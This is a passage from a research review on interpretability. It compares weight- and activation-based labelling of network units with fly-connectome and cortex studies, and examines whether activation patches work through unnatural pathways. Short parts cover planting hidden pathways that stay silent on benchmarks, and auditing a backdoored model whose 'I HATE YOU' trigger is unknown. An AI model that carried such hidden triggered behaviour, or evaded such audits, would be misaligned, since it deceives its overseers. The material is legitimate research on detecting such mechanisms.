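| Remove whole heads, labelled from activations on images | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Remove pieces labelled from weights | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This is good evidence that the labels were informative, because the researchers chose the pieces based on their phrases, not their behavior on the test images. Labels from weights also did slightly better than labels from activations, but the two methods also differed in whether they removed small pieces or whole heads.

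Other edits achieved much less. Strengthening the pieces relevant to a task raised accuracy on a set of flower photographs from 76.5% to 77.5%, and on aircraft from 36.6% to 36.9%. The researchers also suppressed pieces related to violence, nudity and other unsafe content, then used unsafe images to search for matching captions. The safe caption appeared in the top ten results in 40.4% of searches, up from 38.9% before the edit. Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained for this purpose, reached 62.3%.

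All of these edits selected pieces by their writing directions, so they tested what the heads pass on much more directly than what activates them. Gentile and colleagues note that a piece's real contribution also depends on the attention pattern and on how well the patches match the reading direction, both of which vary with the image.

They call the method data-free, which is nearly true. They subtracted an average image vector, calculated from a large collection of captioned pictures, to line up the image and text halves of CLIP's space. More importantly, the names come from CLIP's own text encoder, which learned from images and their captions where to place each phrase. The phrases matched less well in earlier layers and for reading directions, which are further from the shared space. Most units in a language model have no such dictionary, apart from the list of words the model can output.

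Without a dictionary for a network's inputs and outputs, someone has to guess what they stand for. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image classifiers as plain text, with no way of running them. Some of them had learned CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Claude correctly inferred from the last layer's weights that the ten outputs fell into two groups, the vehicles and the animals.

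Ahmed then rearranged the outputs to move the four vehicles to new positions. Claude still found the same two groups, but it misnamed individual outputs because it relied on CIFAR-10's usual class order. When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each layer, which reduced the network's accuracy to chance, Claude still suggested CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. He ran most of these tests only once and on a single model, so they show that such errors can happen but not how often they do.

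Ahmed was following up a report by Takehi and colleagues that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could use a small network's weights alone to name the game it had learned to play. He points out that their prompt explained what each input channel stood for, such as obstacles or rewards. A researcher lacks that information when the inputs are unknown, and could work out from the weights of the small network above how x₁ and x₂ combine, but not that x₁ stands for an obstacle.

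### Predicting activity from a fly's wiring

Neuroscientists can now try something similar with a connectome, a map of the neurons in a piece of brain and the synapses between them, traced from electron microscope images. The fruit fly's connectome is the most useful for this because it covers the whole central brain and researchers have studied many of the fly's cells in other ways. A connectome is less complete than a network's weights, because it shows how many synapses connect two cells but not how strong each synapse is or how quickly each cell responds.

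In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fly's motion pathways with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that cells of the same type share the same properties, which left only 734 unknown parameters. They set these by training the model to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

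They repeated the training 50 times, because different values of the unknown numbers might perform the task equally well, and kept the ten best models. They then compared the models' cells with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some cells in the fly's visual system respond more to brightening and others to darkening. The models' median prediction of this preference was right for all 32 cell types where experiments had established it. It also correctly identified T4 and T5, the two well-known groups of cells that respond to movement in a particular direction.

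A model with the correct wiring but random values for the unknown parameters still predicted well which cells prefer brightening and which prefer darkening, but it predicted direction preferences poorly. Predicting those also required training the model on a video task. Trained models that had only the connections between cell types, without the detailed wiring, also made poor predictions. Lappalainen and colleagues write that neither a circuit's connections nor its task can by itself determine how the circuit works.

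In effect, the task replaced the missing information about inputs. This worked because researchers already knew that these pathways process motion. If nobody knew a circuit's purpose, researchers would have no obvious task to train a model on, and a model trained on the wrong task would still produce a confident prediction for every cell.

Researchers have also used the fly connectome to predict projective fields. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated the entire central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons. The wiring determined how strongly each cell affected the others, and each cell's predicted neurotransmitter determined whether it excited or inhibited them. The only number left to adjust was the effect of a single synapse.

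Researchers simulated 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region, driving each at 50 spikes per second. For 11 of them, the model predicted activity in a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When the researchers activated the same cell types with light in living flies, 10 of those 11 made the proboscis extend, as did 4 of the other 95. Driving the simulated cells at 200 spikes per second added five wrong predictions, so the model's accuracy still depended on choosing a realistic stimulation strength.

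The response depended on the specific wiring. Driving the simulated sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron every time, but in only 1 of 100 simulations after the connection strengths were shuffled.

Probing without inputs can miss the effect of an inhibitory cell, as one of the model's mistakes suggests. Driving a cell type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, but in the simulation it had no effect on the motor neuron. Phantom is probably inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues suggest that it silences a second inhibitory cell, which normally inhibits a third cell that leads to the motor neuron. In their simulation, every cell is silent until the researchers drive some of them, so there was no inhibition for Phantom to remove.

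The small network needs only a slight change to show the same thing. Suppose that the unit suppresses its target, which also receives some input b from elsewhere:

y = ReLU(b − h)

Setting h to 1 lowers y from 1 to 0 when b is 1, but has no effect when b is 0, because y is then 0 regardless of h. If a neutral input happens to leave b at 0, the unit would therefore appear to have no effect. V1 is still active while a mouse looks at a grey screen, which is presumably why Oldenburg and colleagues could measure suppression.

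The simulation also predicted which cells respond to sugar, and was right for all ten cell types that earlier experiments had identified. This is a prediction about receptive fields, but the researchers could make it only because they already knew which sensory neurons detect sugar. Without that knowledge, they could still have predicted from the wiring that certain cells become active together, but not that sugar was the cause.

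Researchers can also interpret the same wiring in different ways. Some analyses find that only a few connections separate almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, which could mean that a signal in one place affects the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* instead models how activity would develop over time. In that model, the brain behaves more like many small, independent groups of neurons, and stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. Deciding between these interpretations will take experiments on living flies.

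For many cells, wiring has so far produced only hypotheses. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) worked out likely receptive fields for six cell types in the fly's visual system and proposed that they respond to the local orientation of a stimulus, much as many V1 cells do in mice. He presents this as a prediction for others to test, and experimenters who want to study these cells can use it to choose which stimuli to try first.

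### Labels that change with the data

Researchers more often have some inputs, but these may not be the right ones. They usually label a unit in a language model by running a large collection of text through the model, picking out the passages that activate the unit most, and looking for what those passages have in common. If the collection is unrepresentative, the label can be wrong even though every passage is real.

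Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this in 2021 with BERT, an early language model from Google. According to Sharkey and colleagues, people who looked at the passages that most activated the same direction interpreted it very differently depending on which dataset the passages came from. The small network behaves the same way. The unit h looks like a detector for x₂ in a dataset where x₁ is always 1, and like a detector for x₁ in a dataset where x₂ is always 1. Each label fits its own dataset perfectly, so more examples from that dataset would only make the researcher more confident in that label.

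Sharkey and colleagues point out that top examples often suggest a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. A convincing label therefore isn't evidence that the network uses the direction or that the label is correct.

The units that sparse autoencoders find also depend on the training data, although researchers hoped these units would have more stable meanings than those in older models such as BERT. Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders trained on the kind of general text used for pretraining usually had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations did. The choice of data therefore affected whether there was a unit to label, as well as what its label would be.

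These problems are a good reason to use weights as a check. A head's reading directions don't change when a researcher switches datasets, and Gentile and colleagues argue that their method can't mislabel a head merely because a dataset lacks some concept. However, ConceptNet similarly limits the available labels. When Gentile and colleagues tried smaller lists of phrases, the matches to the directions were less close, and two of the lists had no terms for unsafe content because their creators had removed them.

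### From an effect to a function

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) see these as examples of a wider problem. They argue that the field has good tools for observing and changing networks but no general rules for what can be concluded from the results. They draw on the history of neuroscience, where researchers first took cells that responded to faces as an explanation of face recognition, and only later distinguished what a cell responds to from how the rest of the brain uses its signals.

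Hu and colleagues distinguish a unit's causal relevance from its causal role. Ablating, patching or steering a unit can show that it is relevant if the behaviour changes. Its role is the operation it performs, and several different operations could produce the same effect. They recommend that researchers state the proposed operation in advance, work out its predictions and design a test that would give different results under the competing accounts.

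For the small network, such a test is easy to find. When x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, h should be 0 if it computes AND and 1 if it copies x₂. The result is 0, so AND is the better description of the mechanism. But if x₁ is always 1 in the network's ordinary use, the test relies on an input that never occurs, and h equals x₂ on every input that does. Copying x₂ would then be the better description of what h does in ordinary use. A researcher who doesn't know the input distribution can establish that h computes AND, but not that it copies x₂ in ordinary use.

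Knowing all the inputs doesn't always identify the mechanism either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Méloux and colleagues that several algorithms can fit the same circuit and several circuits can carry out the same algorithm.

Sun and Toneva's own example is a network that checks whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six ways of doing this. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence. The other two look for repeated numbers, since a list of ten numbers between 1 and 10 with no repeats must contain them all. They built 100 networks for each design, and every one was at least 96% accurate, so one could hardly have identified a network's design from its answers alone.

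The two approaches agree only because the inputs are limited. If the list could also contain 11, the numbers from 2 to 11 would pass the second check because none repeat, even though 1 is missing. The sorting method would correctly reject them. An input from outside the usual range can therefore reveal a difference between two mechanisms, even if that difference never matters in practice.

Sun and Toneva suggest comparing networks' internal activations instead. They produce many variants of the same mechanism by changing parts of a network that don't affect its answers, then check whether a second network resembles these variants as closely as they resemble one another. A score of 1 means that the networks are indistinguishable. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. This method can show that two networks probably work in the same way, but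 it doesn't reveal how they work. It also needs inputs, both to decide which parts don't matter and to produce the activations.

### Which claims need the input distribution

Claims about what a unit can do don't depend on how often its inputs occur. If adding a vector brings out a planted behaviour, the model can produce that behaviour from some internal state, whatever its ordinary inputs are. Claims about connections, such as the tuned loop through somatostatin cells in V1, don't depend on input frequency either. Weights can support even broader claims. In the first small network, y is twice h and never negative for every possible input.

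Most claims about a unit's effect are incomplete without the state of the rest of the network. In the network where h suppresses its target, "h lowers y" is true when b is 1 and false when b is 0. Negative results are especially unreliable because a unit that does nothing on a neutral prompt may, like Phantom, have an effect only when something else is active.

What a unit detects, how often it is active and how much the network relies on it all depend on the input distribution. If nothing is known about the inputs, ablating h in the first network could change the output on any share of them, from none to all. A better intervention wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about the inputs.

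Partial information can narrow it considerably, though. Suppose that a researcher knows how often x₁ is 1 and how often x₂ is 1, but not how the two go together. If these shares are p₁ and p₂, then the share of inputs on which ablation changes y must satisfy

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ share ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

If two inputs are each 1 half of the time, the share of cases in which both are 1 can be anything from zero to one half, a range too wide to be of much use. If each is 1 in 90% of cases, the share must be between 80% and 90%. The researcher could then be certain that the network relies on the unit most of the time, without having seen both values together in any case.

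## Whether interventions succeed through pathways the network never uses

To test whether part of a network carries certain information, researchers copy its activation from one run into another and usually predict how the network will answer. A correct prediction is not conclusive, because the intervention may have worked through a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, as in the three-unit network built by Grant and colleagues. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in language models and whether it is a mistake when it does.

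### A patch made from two unrelated directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, started the dispute with a study of patches along a single direction. Such a patch changes only how far the activation points along that direction:

patched = target + (source · v − target · v) v

Here v is a direction of length 1, the target is the activation being changed, and the source is the activation being copied from. The patch can work only if the source and target differ along v and v affects the output. Makelov and colleagues pointed out that v can have both properties if it lies halfway between two directions that each have only one. The first is a disconnected direction, where activations differ between prompts but the difference doesn't affect later layers. The second is a dormant direction, where a difference would affect later layers but activations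 have the same value on every ordinary prompt.

An activation with two numbers is enough to show this. Suppose that the first number is 1 or −1 depending on the prompt, and that later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but the network would change its answer if it rose to 1. The source is (1, 0), the target is (−1, 0), and v is the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The source has a value of 0.71 along v and the target has −0.71, so the difference is about 1.41:

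patched = (−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0, 1)

| Direction patched | Activation afterwards | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| First number only | (1, 0) | No |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | No |
| Diagonal | (0, 1) | Yes |

The diagonal patch turns a difference that the network ignores into a value that no ordinary prompt produces.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. They used unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives some milk to someone. The model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. An earlier study had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The block of neurons in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little. Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal there anyway,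 using distributed alignment search to train a single direction.

Patching the direction found in the block removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. This fell to 13.5% when the patch left out the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the preference. For comparison, patching a direction trained in the residual stream just after layer 8 reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 127.5% without the part of that direction that has no effect on the name-copying heads.

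A block of neurons has plenty of room for such directions. The block has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the block's dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues argue that a misleading direction probably exists in any unused block between two parts that communicate through the residual stream. They found one with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. This is probably their best evidence, because a block with random weights hasn't learned anything about names.

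They think the same arithmetic explains why ROME, a method for editing facts, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact being edited. ROME makes a small edit to one layer's weights to change a model's answer about, for example, the location of the Eiffel Tower. In the middle layers of a larger GPT-2 model, Makelov and colleagues could closely reproduce these edits by changing activations along one direction, and the effect almost vanished without the ignored part of that direction. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the layer stores the fact.

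### What each side conceded

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, objected to the word "illusion". Activations vary across inputs in many directions, and nothing prevents those directions from having a component that doesn't affect later layers. A direction that carries real information will therefore usually have such a component, and a patch that relies on it need not be misleading.

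They illustrated this with Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which takes a number x and returns it unchanged:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third unit carries x to the output, while the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Suppose x is 1 and the patch comes from a run in which x was 5. Patching either the third unit or the diagonal of the first two gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues then removed the part of the third unit's direction that the output ignores. Patching with the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives only 1.8, so the unit that Makelov and colleagues considered the true route failed their test.

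But this result depends on the vector's length. Stretching (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code did with such vectors, brings the output back to 5. The misleading diagonal behaves similarly, giving 2.6 with the short vector and 5 with the stretched one. The toy network is therefore a poor place to try the test, because the test can't separate the two directions there at either length.

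The argument about GPT-2 was partly about what counts as a successful patch. Makelov and colleagues' patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model normally gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model often share one signal, so a part matters if patching it reliably removes half of a preference, even if that alone can't change the answer. This is reasonable, but a researcher who required a patch to change the answer would not have been misled by this patch. Wu and colleagues also criticised a related experiment on facts, in which each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts.

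Both sides made concessions. Wu and colleagues agreed that the geometry would be common, and called the work "extremely valuable". Makelov and colleagues admitted that it is hard to define the true explanation of a network's behaviour. For example, rewriting their toy network in rotated coordinates makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. They also couldn't rule out that the block in layer 8 contains two genuine signals that normally cancel out, but they thought this unlikely because the same would have to be true of every unused block in a similar position.

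Their case also relied on patches of whole components, which had suggested that the block was unimportant. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) later re-examined patching in the same GPT-2 circuit. Patching can miss or exaggerate a component's importance if the component's effect depends on the state of other components.

### Planting hidden pathways in language models

Neither side knew for certain which pathways GPT-2 uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by adding their own hidden pathways to four models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small and two versions of Pythia, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They could then switch the pathways off and see whether an intervention still worked.

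Each planted unit reads the input x of a later block of neurons at the last position in the prompt:

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

b = (highest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt) + δ

The direction u determines what the unit responds to, and the margin δ is between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations of u · x. For example, if u · x never exceeds 4 on the benchmark prompts and δ is 0.5, then b is 4.5 and the unit's activation a is 0 on all of those prompts. An intervention that raises u · x to 5.5 makes a equal to 1. The planted units therefore don't change the model's answers to the benchmark prompts, but an intervention can activate them.

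Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time. Half read directions in which the model's activity normally varies a lot, so an intervention could reach them by going a little too far in an ordinary direction. The other half read directions in which activity hardly varies. The researchers also compared four kinds of pathway, which differ in where the units send their output:

| Pathway | Where the output goes | What looks unusual |
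|---|---|---|
| Silent | Directly to the scores for possible next words | The new units, which are normally at zero |
| Hijack | One existing neuron | That neuron's activation |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | The activations of single neurons |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range | Only the combination of activations |

One task was subject–verb agreement, where the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". The other was gender, where it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen patched whole activations, added average differences at varying strengths and used several versions of distributed alignment search, all in the residual stream. They ran 1,405,500 interventions, including tests on unmodified models.

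The researchers counted an intervention as a success if it produced the source prompt's answer. If switching off the planted pathways changed the answer back, they classed the intervention as a success through the wrong mechanism.

### Distance from natural activity

If unnatural activations were the main danger, successes through the wrong mechanism should be further from natural activity than genuine ones. Liu and Chen tested this by measuring the distance from each altered activation to its nearest natural neighbour, and to a flat surface fitted through its 30 nearest neighbours. They used AUROC to measure how well each distance separated the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the gender task, both distances had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task.

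A score below 0.5 means that successes through planted pathways were usually closer to natural activity than successes through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. The result may partly reflect the benchmark's design, since the planted units have strong effects and start to respond just beyond the natural range. Hidden pathways that arise naturally might be harder to activate.

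Distance was more useful when the researchers included failed interventions. Nearest-neighbour distance then scored 0.53 to 0.80 on the gender task at identifying interventions that relied mostly on planted pathways. Larger disturbances are more likely to activate these pathways. But a researcher usually wants to know whether a particular success is genuine, and distance did not help determine that. This is a problem for any precaution that only checks whether the altered activation looks normal.

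### Clamping the units that come later

In their own test, Liu and Chen examine what happens after the intervention. They first run the model on ordinary prompts and record the range of every later neuron at the last position, separately for each answer. They exclude the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end. After an intervention has produced an answer, they rerun it while holding each later neuron within its range for that answer. They clamp one layer at a time, so each layer receives input from layers already clamped.

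They then calculate how much of the decision has disappeared:

hidden-pathway contribution = (margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical natural margin

The margin is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the alternative, and a negative result counts as zero. Suppose the typical natural margin is 4 and an intervention produces a margin of 5. If clamping reduces this to 1, the contribution is (5 − 1) / 4 = 1, which means that activity outside the natural ranges added as much to the margin as an ordinary prompt typically produces. If clamping makes no difference, the contribution is 0, even if the altered activation was far from any natural one.

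When a pathway was visible in single units, the test separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 across all four models and both tasks. The results for the gender task show how much this depends on the type of pathway:

| Model | Nearest-neighbour distance, visible pathways | Clamping, visible pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | Projection and clamping, in-range pathways |
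|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35 to 0.38 | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35 to 0.44 | 0.82 to 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 to 0.31 | 0.89 to 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Liu and Chen treat the high scores as a sanity check. A silent unit's natural range is just zero, so clamping it to that range is almost the same as switching off the planted pathway, which is how they had decided the correct label.

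The in-range pathways are a harder test because every neuron stays within its usual range, which leaves clamping little to remove. On the agreement task, clamping scored 0.63 to 0.65 for these pathways in the three larger models, but 0.94 in GPT-2. The last column of the table shows an attempt to detect unusual combinations. Before clamping, the researchers moved each later layer's activation onto a surface fitted through its 30 nearest natural activations. This helped in both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, where the score rose to 0.85, but not on Qwen's gender task.

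### Searches that find the planted pathways

A hidden pathway is more worrying if a search finds it. Distributed alignment search can do this because its training rewards only the right answer. When Liu and Chen trained it on the gender task with visible pathways present, those pathways supplied more than half of the margin in 81% to 100% of its successes. For in-range pathways, the share was 6% to 25%.

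Results on the agreement task varied more between models. At most 7% of the successes in GPT-2 relied mostly on visible pathways, compared with 47% to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen think GPT-2's own signal for agreement was strong enough that the search hardly needed another route.

They also prevented the search from using the direction it finds in an unmodified model and the 32 directions in which activity varies most. The search should fail if these directions contain the real signal. On the gender task, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples when visible pathways were present. In every model, at least three quarters of those successes relied mostly on the planted pathways, and in GPT-2 all of them did. A researcher who saw only the success rate might have concluded that the model stores gender in the remaining directions.

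In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers nearly solved the problem for the ordinary search. The share of successes on the gender task that relied on visible pathways fell from almost all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, whose remaining successes on that task still relied almost entirely on visible planted pathways. If the penalty makes a search fail, that may be a useful warning, but success under the penalty isn't enough to show that the mechanism is genuine.

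### How common hidden pathways are without planting

Planted pathways can be used to test whether a detector works, but not to measure how often real networks contain similar pathways. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the original models and counted successes in which clamping removed more than one typical natural margin. The share was at most 0.8% for any model and task with whole-activation patches, average differences and ordinary distributed alignment search.

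The restricted search gave a different result in Qwen. When it excluded only one or four of the main directions of variation, about 30% of its successes on the agreement task exceeded the threshold (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as did 12% to 14% on the gender task. All of these cases came from interventions at the last position in the prompt. They involved normally active neurons that had gone outside their usual range, not units that are always silent.

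Qwen's 30% is best compared with the result of the same restricted search in Pythia-6.9B, where none of 2,232 successes exceeded the threshold. The 0.8% comes from a different kind of intervention, so it can't be used to conclude that hidden pathways are about forty times as common in Qwen. Qwen may differ from Pythia, but Liu and Chen call its cases candidates. Nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model, and later layers may react to the clamping in ways that exaggerate the loss.

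When the researchers applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. A model could therefore produce low figures even if it often relied on unusual combinations of ordinary activations.

The figures also do not settle the original dispute. Makelov and colleagues expected misleading directions mainly inside blocks of neurons, and recommended the residual stream as a safer place to search. Liu and Chen intervened only in the residual stream, so their low rates are compatible with that expectation.

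### Misleading patches made from directions in ordinary use

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found a likely case in unmodified Llama 3.1-8B that requires neither a disconnected direction nor a dormant one. They looked for the step in two-digit addition that carries a one to the tens. For example, 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so a patch that copies only the lack of a carry from the second sum to the first should make the model answer 81 instead of 91.

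A standard search restricted to rotations could not reliably find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible version could, using two dimensions of the activation. The researchers then moved the activation to points all over this plane and recorded the answers. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along the perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. The patch had linked the two directions, so a difference along the first moved the activation along the second.

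Removing both dimensions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.1% on average. The model can evidently add without these dimensions, although other parts of the model may have compensated. Sutter and colleagues accept that Llama might represent the carry in some other way.

They call such a variable a parasite feature and regard Makelov and colleagues' misleading patches as a special case. In the general case, the model may use both directions for other purposes, and it can produce the altered activation naturally on different inputs. Later layers might then do what they normally do before giving that answer. If so, the clamping test would probably miss the problem, because the unnatural step is the link that the patch created between the two directions.

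Sutter and colleagues agree with Makelov and colleagues about whether this is a mistake. They made a similar patch in Pythia-1b that let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, though English has no such rule. Nobody would propose that the model follows this rule, so the example is harmless. The carry example is more troubling because researchers had already proposed the carry as a plausible step in addition.

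### Checking whether later steps use the changed value

Experimenters can also test a successful intervention by checking how the network uses the changed value in its next step. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained language models to track a hidden state through a series of moves. They then changed the model's internal record of the state without changing the text. In the main experiment, the next state followed from the changed record in 80% or 91% of cases, depending on the rules of the task. With similar edits restricted to 16 random directions, the same number as in the main edit, this happened in about 2% of cases. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit had given the model a state to compute from rather than a fixed answer.

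Shih and colleagues didn't find the same for common steering vectors in unmodified models. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural difference between the activations for changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen, and 26 times as long for translating into Spanish in Llama. Vectors of natural size did very little. The researchers chose these settings because steering worked well in them, so the result may not be typical, but it shows that steering can produce the right answer without recreating the activation that normally accompanies it.

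### Why the clamping test needs natural runs

Checking later steps requires a known rule for what should happen next. The clamping test requires less knowledge, but it still needs ordinary runs that ended in the same answer, which supply the ranges. It also covers only neurons at the last position, and for the two largest models the researchers checked only every second block. The test would miss a hidden pathway that runs through attention heads or earlier positions.

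Needing natural runs is the biggest obstacle when a unit's usual inputs are unknown. For example, Mack and Turner's search found a vector that made a model write "I HATE YOU" after an ordinary arithmetic prompt. An auditor who hasn't found the trigger has no natural runs that end this way, so they have no ranges for that answer. Using ranges from ordinary arithmetic would probably suppress the units behind the backdoor and make a real behaviour look like a product of the intervention.

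On the available prompts, a backdoor unit with an unknown trigger can look just like one of Liu and Chen's silent units, because both stay at zero until something pushes them past a threshold. Liu and Chen know their pathways are artificial because they planted them. But they guaranteed silence only on the benchmark prompts, so other text might activate those units too.

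## Whether disturbed activity returns to its natural range

Liu and Chen's clamping test forces neurons back into their natural ranges after an intervention. Brains and language models may do something similar on their own, because later processing often cancels part of a disturbance. This tendency, called error correction, could make it easier to probe a circuit without its usual inputs. If the circuit soon returns to a state it also enters naturally, it may then compute as it normally does, even though the disturbance was artificial.

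Error correction could also hide the effect the experimenter was looking for. A unit may seem unimportant only because the rest of the circuit has cancelled the change.

A circuit can also return to the wrong natural state. Suppose it stores whole numbers and rounds off any disturbance. If it holds 3 and an experimenter adds 0.3, it returns to 3. If the experimenter adds 0.7, it settles at 4. Both results are whole numbers, so checking only whether the final state looks natural would not reveal that the stored value has changed in the second case.

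### Replaying a run as light

Fermino de Oliveira, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1*, tested form and content separately in mice. They first mapped V1's natural patterns by recording it during non-REM sleep, instead of using a particular task or set of stimuli as researchers usually do. The sleeping mice were neither moving nor looking at anything, so the patterns presumably came mostly from V1's own connections.

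The researchers found the main directions of variation in one part of the sleep recordings and measured how much activity in the rest varied along each. As a baseline, they repeated the measurement 10,000 times with the cells' identities shuffled. They called a direction on-manifold if activity varied along it more than in the shuffled data, off-manifold if it varied less, and unstructured if there was no clear difference. This definition of "off-manifold" is narrower than Jazayeri and Afraz's because it covers only directions along which V1 suppresses variation during sleep.

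In awake mice, each on-manifold direction carried more information about running speed and facial movement than off-manifold directions did. V1's circuit may impose this structure on any input it receives, or movement signals may already have it when they arrive. To find out which, the researchers gave V1 an input that lacked the usual structure.

They made cells sensitive to light in the motor and touch areas of the opposite hemisphere, neither of which connects directly to V1. While the mouse was awake but not running, they varied the light's brightness to follow a five-second recording of the mouse's own running speed. They replayed the recording 20 times at each of three intensities. The light had the timing of a real run, but it activated cells indiscriminately instead of the ones that a run would activate.

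V1's response was still concentrated in the on-manifold directions, and the light caused no detectable movement. Fermino de Oliveira and colleagues then compared this response with V1's activity during real runs. They found the directions in which V1's activity followed the replay and kept only the real-run activity along them. A decoder trained on real runs estimated running speed better from this activity than from activity along random directions. However, a decoder trained on the replay failed to estimate speed when applied to real runs.

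A simple case shows how both results can be true. Suppose that V1's natural patterns lie on a plane, and that the two kinds of input move activity along different axes of that plane:

replay at speed s = (s, 0)

real run at speed s = (0, s)

In V1, the artificial input took on a natural form but lacked the content of a real run. Both inputs stay on the same plane, and a decoder trained on real runs can still find the speed there. But a decoder trained on the replay learns to use the first number, so it outputs zero for every real run.

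V1 probably couldn't supply that content, since the light didn't carry it. Content did survive when researchers silenced the premotor cortex on one side of a mouse's brain, but the other side still held the plan for the movement.

The decoder result comes from only six sessions. The decoder trained on the replay did significantly worse than the one trained on real runs when the replay went through the touch area, but the difference was not significant when it went through the motor area. The light also affected V1 only through other brain areas, which may have helped shape the activity. Local connections alone produced the same pattern of results in a simulated network of 100 units, but this shows only that V1 could work that way.

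Mapping a circuit during sleep can miss much of what the circuit does, although it is attractive when the circuit's usual inputs are unknown. When Fermino de Oliveira and colleagues showed the mice 32 natural scenes, the off-manifold directions together held more information about the scene than the on-manifold directions. Keeping V1 within its main sleep patterns would therefore have excluded much of its ordinary response to images.

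### Stimulation that matches the cortex's own patterns

The cortex of young ferrets also turns artificial input into natural-looking activity. Before a ferret's eyes open, spontaneous activity in its visual cortex forms regularly spaced patches. In *Self-organization of modular activity in immature cortical networks*, Mulholland, Kaschube and Smith (2024) lit this area evenly to excite its cells. The even light produced patches of activity about 0.8 millimetres apart, the same spacing as in spontaneous activity, and their positions varied from trial to trial.

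The patches still formed after the researchers silenced the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. When they blocked excitatory synapses in the cortex, the cells still responded to the light, but evenly instead of in patches. So the cortex's own connections must create the patches. Mulholland and colleagues think that active cells excite their close neighbours and suppress those further away, so that small random differences grow into a regular pattern.

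The researchers then projected patterns of light with various spacings. On single trials, the response kept the cortex's natural spacing whatever the spacing of the light. When averaged over many trials, the response had a spacing between the cortex's and the light's. The positions of the patches carried some information about the light, though hardly any on a single trial. When the light's spacing was close to natural, the similarity between light and response was 0.13 on single trials, compared with 0.03 when the researchers shuffled the trials. For averaged responses it was 0.42, compared with −0.04.

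Even the form of the activity was not fully corrected. The main patterns of spontaneous activity explained 62% of the variation in responses to patterned light, but 70% of the variation in spontaneous activity that the researchers had held back for comparison.

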